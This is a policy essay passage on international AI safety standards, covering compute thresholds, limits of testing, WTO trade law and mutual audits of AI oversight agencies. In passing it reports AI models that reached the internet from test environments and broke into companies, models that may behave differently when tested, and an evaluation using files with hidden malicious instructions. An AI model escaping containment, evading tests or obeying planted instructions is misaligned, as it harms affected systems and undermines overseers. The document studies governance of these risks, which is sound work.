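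operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves half that speed in practice. The chips together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the developer crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after a million seconds, or about twelve days. An outsider with the chip records could check this.

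However, the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computation, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one. The EU uses the threshold to decide which models deserve closer attention, not to judge whether they are safe.

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can and will do, and a test can miss both. If testers fail to get useful instructions for a weapon out of a model, the model may be unable to produce them, or the testers may not have asked in the right way. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

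Even a perfectly realistic test can't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if people used the model for a million similar tasks daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials. That may be feasible for short questions, but hardly for tasks that take a model many hours.

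Some useful requirements avoid this problem because they concern the developer's precautions. For example, an inspector can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet. Anthropic's four cases began when models reached the internet from test environments, so a containment standard would address a failure that has already happened. According to Reuters, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If he is right, that is a reason to want a containment standard, since much of the purpose of aviation standards is to prevent engineering failures.

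An auditor could also turn the four layers of the White House accord into questions like ICAO's, such as whether the company has an external auditor and whether the board committee receives the auditor's reports. The answers would produce a score, but ICAO's audits have found many states that do well on written law and poorly on enforcement. An AI company could likewise set up every committee and leave faults unfixed, so outside evaluators would need to check whether the company had fixed them. It is harder to say how one state could check another's claims.

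### How long a standard takes

Writing a standard takes much longer than replacing an AI model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The table assumes a slower pace, in which one company releases a new model every three months.

| Text | Time to agree it | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Just over 9 months | 3 |
| First Basel accord, from the Anglo-American proposal | 18 months | 6 |
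| Typical ICAO standard | 2 years | 8 |
| Typical ISO standard | About 3 years | 12 |
| Codex standard, at the normal time limit | 5 years | 20 |

These figures do not include the time governments and firms need to apply a standard, which has already reached nine years in the United States for the final part of Basel III. A dispute can also delay agreement for decades, as with the Codex limits on the milk hormone BST.

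AI models' abilities also change while a standard is being drafted. The AI evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software task a model could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold (2 to the power of 24/7) over the two years that ICAO needs for a typical standard. A test that was hard when the drafters chose it could be trivial by the time it applied.

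Ng Cher Pong, head of Singapore's media and technology regulator, told the April meeting that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace" (Galvez 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). Yet his own proposal faces the usual ISO process of review and balloting, which takes several years.

Banking offers a partial solution. The Basel Committee has kept its 8% ratio since 1988 while repeatedly rewriting the rules for measuring risk. An AI standard could similarly set lasting duties, such as testing before release and reporting incidents, and leave the tests to an annex that a smaller technical group revises every few months. The EU's code took only nine months, partly because independent experts drafted it and no government had to vote on each paragraph. That faster process also meant weaker consent, since Meta could refuse to sign and China and the United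 States had no part in approving the text.

### Whether it is too early

People who think frontier standards are premature can point out that nobody has shown which tests predict real harm. A standard may give a poor test official status, and developers would then train their models to pass it. The 1988 banking accord created a similar problem by requiring the same capital for loans to strong and weak companies, which encouraged banks to move safer loans off their books and keep the riskier ones.

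A second worry is that the largest companies will write rules that suit themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris Call, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits his position, since the Paris Call is a declaration open to many governments and companies rather than a standards body that three competitors set up.

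Others doubt that new standards are needed. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

On the other side, Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, argued in April that standards can no longer wait for mature markets and "must evolve alongside emerging technologies." The incidents of 2026 strengthen that argument, since models have already broken into real systems while their developers were testing them. Waiting would also leave the choice of precautions to the companies. The first Basel accord, though flawed, gave supervisors a common measure that they could correct later.

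There is a persuasive case for waiting to set pass marks on dangerous capabilities. A treaty that declared a model safe if it scored below 20% on a particular biology test would probably be out of date before it took effect, and could mislead governments in the meantime. The case for waiting is much weaker for containment, incident reporting and access for outside evaluators, because an inspector could check all three now without knowing which test predicts a catastrophe.

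Incident reporting may be the easiest place to start. The EU's code already has categories and deadlines, and the signatories of the Paris Call recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way. Washington and Beijing have a channel but no published definition of what should go through it. To agree on one, the two governments would only have to decide which events are serious enough to report and how many days a developer has to report them, without revealing how their models work.

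## Whether trade law could carry AI safety standards

Codex limits gained most of their legal force from a treaty that the Codex Commission did not write. An AI safety standard might gain force the same way, through the WTO's TBT Agreement. Peru used that agreement to get the EU to change its rule on tinned sardines. According to UNCTAD's training course *Technical Barriers to Trade*, the agreement aims to prevent unnecessary obstacles to trade and to leave governments enough freedom to protect health and national security.

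The argument for using it on AI goes like this:

1. Rules about AI models fall under the TBT Agreement.
2. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations.
3. Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that a regulation in accordance with such a standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.
4. An AI safety standard can be a relevant international standard.
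5. A government that departs from it therefore has to justify itself, and most governments will find it easier to comply.

The argument works for some AI products and some standards. It fails for governments that do not regulate AI at all, the governments where a safety standard is most needed.

### How much Articles 2.4 and 2.5 require

Article 2.4 excuses a government from using a standard that would not suit its purpose. One possible reason it gives is "fundamental technological problems" (WTO, *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*). Developers replace their models much faster than ISO writes standards, so a government could often argue that a standard no longer fits the models on sale.

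The complaining country would need evidence to answer that argument. Peru could answer the EU with facts about labels and shoppers, but a country defending an AI standard would have to show that passing the test makes a model safe enough, which the test's designers may be unable to prove.

Article 2.5 protects a government that follows a standard, but only if its regulation pursues an aim named in Article 2.2, such as safety or national security. A rule against models that help with cyberattacks would qualify. A rule against biased hiring software might not, because the list does not mention fundamental rights. This protection does not cover claims of discrimination. It also does not cover procedures for testing and certifying products, as Azevedo (2025) points out in *From Transparency to Standards*, and much of the current work on AI standards concerns testing.

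### Goods, services and downloads

The TBT Agreement covers only goods, so its effect depends on how a model reaches its users.

| How the model reaches the user | Probable status | Effect of an international standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a car, robot or medical device | Part of a good | Governments must use it as a basis for technical regulations |
| Over the internet, running on the developer's computers | A service | Panels take it into account in some cases |
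| As a file that the user downloads and runs | Disputed | Depends on the classification |

WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good, a service or something else. From 1998 they avoided part of the problem by promising not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That promise has lapsed, and a General Council meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

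People mostly use frontier models over the internet, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) probably matters more than the TBT Agreement. Under GATS, a government must normally treat suppliers from all WTO members alike, but it has to open its market to foreign suppliers or treat them like its own only in the sectors it has listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s, but the Appellate Body ruled in a case about Chinese restrictions on publications and music that a general term can cover newer forms of a service. A commitment on computer services may therefore cover an AI model. However, countries have made only modest commitments on services that rely heavily on AI, according to Sheng Lu Fashion's *2025 World Trade Report* (2025), a blog summary of the WTO's annual report.

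GATS also gives standards much less weight. Under Article VI.5, a country that complains about a technical standard in a listed sector must show that the standard undermines the government's commitment and that nobody could reasonably have expected such a rule when the government made it. A panel takes account of international standards, but only those the government already applies. GATS has no general duty to use international standards and no presumption in favour of governments that do.

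WTO members could write new rules for digital trade, but they are struggling to agree on the status of those already negotiated. Sixty-seven members have concluded an agreement on electronic commerce, but others have blocked it from the WTO's rulebook. At a July 2026 meeting, India and Pakistan questioned the group's interim arrangements, and the United States said the deal was not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The agreement would do little for AI safety anyway, since the negotiations did not directly address AI. Smaller trade deals also do little. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted five with provisions on AI, and most such provisions only encourage cooperation.

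### Rules about models and rules about developers

Even when a model is part of a good, Article 2.4 applies only to "technical regulations". Under the Appellate Body's test, a measure is a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product, sets characteristics for that product and is mandatory. According to Azevedo, the legal scholar Marta Soprana argues that the EU's AI Act meets all three conditions.

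Azevedo is less certain, because much of the Act concerns how developers work. In a dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body held that a production method counts only if it is closely enough connected to the product's characteristics. A later panel, in a dispute over Malaysian palm oil, was more generous and treated "renewable" as a characteristic of a biofuel, although the word describes where the fuel came from more than what it is.

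A rule that a model must refuse to write malware concerns the model itself, whereas a rule that a developer must keep its test machines off the internet concerns the developer's premises, and nobody could tell from the finished model whether the developer had obeyed it. A duty to report incidents is even further from a product characteristic. Containment and incident reporting are the standards that governments could agree on soonest, but they fit the TBT Agreement badly. Pass marks for dangerous capabilities fit it better, but experts do not yet know how to set them.

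### Who can write an international standard

The SPS Agreement names the Codex as its source of food standards, but the TBT Agreement has no list of approved bodies. Azevedo notes that governments can therefore choose whichever body suits them. In 2000 the TBT Committee, which includes all WTO members, adopted six principles for international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries.

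Openness decided a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have used a standard written under a dolphin conservation agreement. New countries could join that agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a body is open if the invitation follows automatically once a WTO member expresses interest. The dolphin agreement failed this test, so its standard did not count as international.

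A standard from ISO and the IEC would probably qualify, since countries generally join through their national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee had published 37 standards by August 2025 and was working on another 47. A government opposed to one of them could object that few African, Latin American or South Asian countries take part, but that objection would be stronger if those countries were barred from joining.

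The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would almost certainly not qualify if its members were companies. Nor would the EU's code of practice, because it is the text of a single jurisdiction. The governments that signed the Paris Call could create a qualifying body, but only if every WTO member, including China and the United States, could join on request. A small group of allies would do better to write a draft and submit it to ISO. That would take years and give their rivals a say in the text, but it would also give governments outside the group a chance to shape the rule before a panel applied it to them.

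### Governments without AI rules

Article 2.4 applies only where "technical regulations are required", so it does not oblige a government that decides it needs no AI regulation to use a standard.

Suppose an international standard requires models to refuse 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. One country demands 99.9%, another demands 99% and a third has no rule. Exporting countries can challenge the first country's rule, while the second's is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. No country can challenge the third for having no rule, although its developers may be selling the most dangerous models. Trade law treats Codex food standards the same way, but lax food rules mostly harm the people who eat the food. A poorly guarded AI model can be used to attack computers even in countries that never allowed its sale.

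The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* lists "laxer regulations", along with export restrictions, among the measures that governments may use at their neighbours' expense if they do not cooperate. But lax regulation of AI companies is not a subsidy in the WTO's sense, which normally requires a financial contribution such as a grant or a tax break.

Trade law could still help governments that want to regulate but fear a trade complaint, though it would put no pressure on others to regulate. Under Article 2.5, a small country could copy an ISO standard into law and be fairly safe from a challenge by the United States or China. It would also avoid the cost of designing its own tests.

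### If the EU refused a foreign model

Suppose ISO publishes a test of 10,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and a model must refuse at least 99% of them to pass. An American model refuses 99.5%, but EU law requires 99.9%, so the EU bars the model from its market.

If the model controls a household robot, the United States can complain under the TBT Agreement. The EU has departed from the standard, so it has no presumption in its favour, but the United States must still show that the ISO pass mark would achieve what the EU wants. The EU could reply that if attackers sent a million requests, a model that only just met the ISO standard would answer about 10,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at the EU's pass mark. The agreement's preamble recognises each government's right to choose its level of protection, so the EU would probably win this part of the case if it had good evidence that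 the difference matters.

The Americans would have a better argument if they could show discrimination. If the EU had admitted a French model with the same score, it could hardly claim that a model scoring 99.5% was too dangerous.

If Europeans use the model over the internet, the United States would have to rely on the EU's GATS commitments, which are broad for computer services. The EU could invoke the GATS exception for measures necessary to protect public order or human life.

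The law would be the same for a Chinese model, but a complaint by China might be more effective. China and the EU both belong to the interim arrangement for appeals, so the EU could not block a ruling as it could if the United States brought the complaint. But the EU might be more willing to call a Chinese model a security risk.

### The national security exception

The main WTO treaties on goods and services let a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, in certain circumstances. These include supplying armed forces and acting in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each government alone decides whether it meets these conditions.

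Panels have disagreed since 2019, when one ruled on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. It held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists. A government has wide freedom to define its own security interests, but it must act in good faith and its measure must be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly amounted to an emergency.

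A 2020 panel applied the same approach to Saudi Arabia, which had cut off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that security could justify measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it saw no connection between security and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel showing the broadcaster's programmes.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States twice. One found that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was not an emergency that could justify American tariffs. Another rejected a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China", because relations had deteriorated but not broken down. The United States appealed both rulings to the WTO's appeals body, which no longer functions, so neither took effect.

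On this reading, a government could not easily use the exception to block a rival's AI models because of accident risk. The United States and China are competing hard over AI, but their leaders met in November 2026 and the two countries still trade, so a panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would probably not find an emergency. The ordinary health and safety exceptions are a better fit for accidents, since a model that escapes its developer's test environment is dangerous whether or not its home country is hostile. The exception for military supplies might cover chips or models that armed forces use, though panels have said little about its scope.

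In practice, governments can use the security exception more broadly than the rulings allow. A government outside the interim appeal arrangement can invoke security, lose and appeal, whether it wants to keep out unsafe models or avoid a safety standard it dislikes.

### Could a ban on uncertified countries survive?

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries' AI oversight and that members ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. In an appendix, they argue that such bans could satisfy trade law and that the body's standards could serve as the international standards that the TBT Agreement calls for.

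A ban would probably have to pass the WTO's necessity test, which considers the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues consider public safety important enough to justify a heavy restriction on trade. They say the ban's contribution to safety and the availability of less restrictive alternatives depend on how governments design it, but they think a ban based on agreed standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks. They also note that panels have applied the test inconsistently, and that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

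The hardest question is probably whether a less restrictive measure would work. A ban on models from uncertified countries shuts out a careful developer because its government is careless, and that developer could ask why the importing country does not test its model instead. The United States faced a similar objection when it banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body criticised the United States for turning away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets merely because they came from the waters of uncertified countries. In 2001 it accepted a revised scheme that let countries qualify with programmes comparable in effectiveness to the American one.

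That second ruling helps Trager and colleagues, because certification by country can survive a trade challenge if it is flexible enough. They also have a stronger case than the United States had over shrimp for not relying on tests alone. An inspector can check a net, but a model may pass every test and fail later, so a regulator that continuously monitors the developer may offer protection that a test at the border cannot.

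Doubts about the ban's contribution are more serious. A ban on goods would stop an unsafe robot at the port, but it would not stop someone from using an unsafe model in an uncertified country to attack a European hospital. The ban might push that country to improve its oversight, but a panel would want some reason to believe this. Customs officers would also have to find out which AI models went into each product. A loosely written ban might catch a toy whose designer once consulted a chatbot, and a ban is harder to defend the more ordinary trade it stops.

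Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries might start the certification scheme and expand it later. Under the dolphin ruling, the certifying body's standards would not count as international until any WTO member could join the body on request.

### What governments have raised so far

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in November 2021, which gave other members a chance to object before the text was final. The notification did not settle whether the Act is a technical regulation, since governments lose nothing by notifying a measure that turns out to fall outside the TBT Agreement.

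In March 2022, China objected to parts of the EU's draft AI Act. It wanted the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and to drop inspectors' power to see a system's source code. The EU replied that a broad definition would allow for future technology, and that authorities needed the code to check high-risk systems but would have to give reasons for requesting it. China later raised concerns about the testing procedures and the size of the penalties. The EU kept the source code power in the final Act, with conditions.

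Counts of such disputes differ. Azevedo estimated that by June 2025 members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised about 50 formal concerns over them. Those figures cover drones, 5G equipment and many other products as well as AI. The WTO counts 80 concerns that "have focused on AI", according to a summary republished by eTrade for all, a development partnership. Its higher figure may include concerns raised in other committees, or concerns about rules on hardware such as chips. The *World Trade Report* found that members' discussions of AI had dealt more with goods than with services.

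Digital products seem unusually contentious. Azevedo estimates that about 10% of digital measures led to a concern. Across all products, members made 56,314 notifications and raised 846 concerns between 1995 and November 2024, a rate of about 1.5%, although the two percentages may be based on different ways of counting notifications. Only 11 TBT cases had become formal disputes by then.

The committee's members discussed 201 concerns of all kinds in the year to mid-October 2025, according to a WTO monitoring report, and 79 at a single meeting in November 2026 (WTO, *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting*, 2026). It is harder to say how often these talks change a law. The WTO's council for goods, a separate body, has better records of outcomes. Its members reported that they had fully or partly resolved 35% of the 241 concerns raised there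 between 1995 and May 2026 (WTO, *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns*, 2026).

Azevedo sees the TBT Committee as a valuable place to compare AI rules before they become fixed, particularly while the appeals system is not working. But she found from its minutes that members ask important questions and rarely examine them in depth or propose technical solutions. Members settle many concerns privately, so other governments cannot learn what was agreed.

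## Whether states could inspect one another's AI oversight

WTO members can question each other's AI rules, but no international body seems to check whether governments enforce them. The Basel Committee and ICAO check their members, and governments could use similar reviews for AI if they agreed on what to ask and whom to send.

### Eleven audit questions

Most published proposals call for audits of AI developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of government AI institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and governance practices, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine a whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. A review like ICAO's would instead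 examine the government agency that supervises those companies.

The table sketches a set of inspection questions, each answered yes or no, as in an ICAO audit. "Secret material" means anything a government or company would not normally show a foreigner, from trade secrets to classified security plans.

| No. | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can the agency demand documents and test results from any frontier developer? | Public documents |
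| 2 | Can it delay, restrict or stop a model's release? | Public documents |
| 3 | Do its powers cover models that a developer uses only inside the company? | Public documents |
| 4 | Does the law define a reportable incident and set a deadline for reporting it? | Public documents |
| 5 | Does the agency have enough staff who can test a frontier model themselves? | Interviews |
| 6 | Can staff record a bad result without approval from the developer or a minister? | Interviews |
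| 7 | Do testers get models early enough to finish before release? | Interviews |
| 8 | Do they get the access they need, such as a version without its safeguards? | Interviews |
| 9 | Did developers report recent incidents on time? | Secret material |
| 10 | Did the agency check that developers fixed the faults it found? | Secret material |
| 11 | Does the agency protect the models and test results it holds from theft? | Secret material |

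Anyone could start answering the first four questions today. The EU would pass question 2, because under the AI Act the European Commission can ask developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine those that refuse. China would pass it for public chatbots, which companies must register. It is less clear whether China's regulators could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

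The US federal government would probably fail question 2. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but developers take part voluntarily (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls the American review "nominally" voluntary. If companies are afraid to refuse, the government has more power than its documents suggest, and reviewers would learn this only by interviewing the companies.

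A state would also need more than a compulsory test to pass an inspection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework that would require testing by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, which is the subject of question 5.

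California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would complicate a review of the United States. The law relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). ICAO audits national governments, but AI reviewers could hardly ignore a law that covers most of the leading American developers. They would have to decide whether the United States can pass on the basis of a state law.

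Drafting a definition can take years, even though Question 4 looks like the easiest to satisfy. Four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, American officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development, quotes Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Forum calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. A speech would not count as evidence, but a published regulation with categories and deadlines would.

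Answering questions 7 and 8 requires cooperation from officials. The White House's cyber office declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the voluntary testing framework, even though the two sides had reached an agreement after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Foreign reviewers relying only on public documents would also lack this information.

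Reviewing only public documents could also reverse the ranking of states. Suppose country A passes all four public questions and two of the other seven, while country B passes two public questions and five of the others. A would score 100% and B 50% on public documents, but A would score 55% and B 64% on the full audit. A review limited to public documents would reward compliance on paper, as the Basel Committee's reviews of banking rules can.

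### Why inspecting an agency reveals less

Inspecting an agency is less intrusive than inspecting a model or a training run. To check limits on training, a government would need to know where another country's AI chips are, how that country uses them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. That could require foreign inspectors in data centres or monitoring devices on chips, either of which might reveal how much computing power a country has and how its developers train their models.

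Reviewers need some access to a finished model to inspect it. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are the most sensitive part because anyone who copies them can run the model. Even foreign reviewers who can only ask the model questions might learn what it can do in a cyberattack, or collect its answers to train a rival model.

An agency's files reveal much less, especially if officials black out the technical details. Suppose a developer had five days to report a security breach. The file shows that the developer reported it on day four, the agency demanded a fix the next week, and an inspector confirmed the fix six weeks later. A reviewer can answer questions 9 and 10 for this incident without knowing how the model got in.

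A small sample of files can reveal widespread mishandling if reviewers choose it at random. If an agency has mishandled 20% of a large set of cases, a random sample of ten has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one of them. The agency must not know in advance which files the reviewers will pick.

Random sampling cannot find an incident that nobody reported, though, and a determined government could falsify its files. Reviewers could compare the agency's list with press reports and with what employees tell them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one way to verify developers' claims, and adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

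A review of the agency would find out whether someone competent had looked for problems and acted on them. A good grade would not mean that the country's models were safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that model tests cannot yet give confident assurance of safety.

That could be enough to affect how a rival behaves. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. Each government would still need some confidence that the other was keeping to it. Suppose a government will maintain strict rules only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival enforces similar ones, and it starts out 60% sure. A thorough review passes 95% of governments that enforce their rules and 30% of those that don't. If the rival passes, the government's confidence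 rises to 83%:

0.6 × 0.95 ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.83

A review of written law might pass 90% of the governments that don't enforce it. A pass would then raise another government's confidence in enforcement only to 61%, and that government would drop its own rules. The figures are invented, but the interviews and secret files in the audit would make it hard for a negligent government to pass.

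### The US–China verification paper

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments. Shih, Song and their ten co-authors come from China, the United States and elsewhere. They do not speak for their governments, but it is useful that scholars from both sides could agree on a text.

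Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation between the two countries and then examine how a governance goal can become a checkable claim. For example, two governments might share the goal of keeping models from attacking outside systems during tests. They would first turn this into a rule, such as requiring developers to run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet. The checkable claim could be that the national agency has inspected every such test site in the past six months and that the developer fixed each problem it found within 30 days.

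Turning the goal into a claim involves some tedious choices. For example, a test machine might connect only to the company's internal network, which connects to the internet. The two governments would have to decide whether that counts as a route to the internet. One lesson Panda (2026) draws from nuclear arms control in *Trust, but P(verify)* is that definitions and mechanics are annoying but critical.

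Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verifying such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The table shows how each might apply to the test machines.

| Approach | Possible check on the test machines | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Reviewers read the agency's inspection files and interview its inspectors | Methods exist in banking and aviation, but no international AI version does |
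| Proof-based | Cryptography shows that a test ran in approved, isolated software, without revealing the model | Small trials |
| Infrastructure-based | Logs from the data centre or its hardware show no outside connections | Ordinary logs exist; hardware that both rivals trust does not |

Shih and colleagues say only that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so the readiness column rests on other work. The oversight-based approach is the furthest along because it needs people more than new technology. According to the 2025 UN brief, the EU, the United States and China all had laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety. A review of states could build on these bodies.

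A proof-based check lets one side run an agreed program on its private data and show the other side the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. The other side never sees the data, according to an article on AI treaties in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. The article also describes a pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic. Dong, a Tsinghua University scholar, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That may be right for a single test, but proving facts about a whole frontier training run would take far more computation.

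The simplest infrastructure-based checks would focus on data centres and their power supplies, which are large enough to see. An agreement could also require data-centre owners to hand over usage logs, as an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, suggested. A more experimental check would rely on chips that use cryptography to report how they have been used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford and many other institutions, concluded that governments could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology.

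Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both trust. This matters most for devices and software. If American engineers designed a monitoring chip alone, China would have reason to suspect a backdoor, and the Americans would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. An audit questionnaire has no hidden parts, which is another reason to begin with it.

### Who could staff the reviews

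Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

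The members have published three joint tests of AI models.

| Date | Lead institutes | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | One open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | How to test models in different languages |
| 2025 | Singapore, UK | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity |

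The test of AI agents shows how closely these institutes can work together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks. Members gave two models tasks in several languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but came with a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators checked the judges. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says the main purpose was to learn about testing methods, not to rank models. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States.

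Participation was also unequal. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the three tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating results to designing tasks about phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give a country authority over it.

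A review of government oversight could be more equal, because it mostly requires people who can read laws, interview officials and follow up on files. A Kenyan lawyer would not need computing power to find out whether an agency had the right to stop a model's release. The countries that run the models could still dominate the choice of review questions, so all members would need a say in writing them.

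NAAIMES would have to change its work considerably to take this on. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), helps outside evaluators run existing tests that computers can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. The members plan to work on agents next. Grading each other's governments would be a bigger and more political step, and many of the institutes have no regulatory powers through which to gain experience of enforcement.

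China is not a member, and it has no single body to invite. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers chatbots and has legal power over the companies that offer them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, brings together universities and state-backed laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese expertise abroad but does not regulate developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that neither the Chinese nor the US government combines testing expertise and legal authority in one body. A team reviewing either country would therefore have to interview several agencies, and might find that each assumed another was following up.

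*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) proposed three groupings of countries for standards work, which governments could use side by side. The countries that signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit, including the United States, the UK and Japan, could move fastest, and might agree on safety thresholds because they had similar values. The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group, could work on standards that build trust, such as incident response plans. A worldwide group modelled on the ISO/IEC committee on AI would be the slowest but the most legitimate.

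Fort's division still fits the politics of 2026. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but nobody expects them to adopt common pass marks soon. A mutual review could start with questions 4, 9 and 10, which cover how a government defines, receives and follows up on incident reports.

Other proposals could help prepare for mutual inspections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the two countries share some methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, and use unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants countries with national AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts, arguing that technical work should start even while an agreement looks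 unlikely.

Reviews would be politically easier if governments chose assessors from other jurisdictions, as the Basel Committee does. Someone from Singapore might lead a review of China's AI oversight, and someone from Japan or Kenya might lead a review of the United States. China and the United States could each have one official on the team reviewing the other, if both accepted the same terms.

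### Objections

Governments will worry about espionage. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs, an accusation China denied (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). American officials will be reluctant to show Chinese reviewers how they test models. China has its own reasons for caution, and has objected at the WTO to letting EU inspectors see source code.

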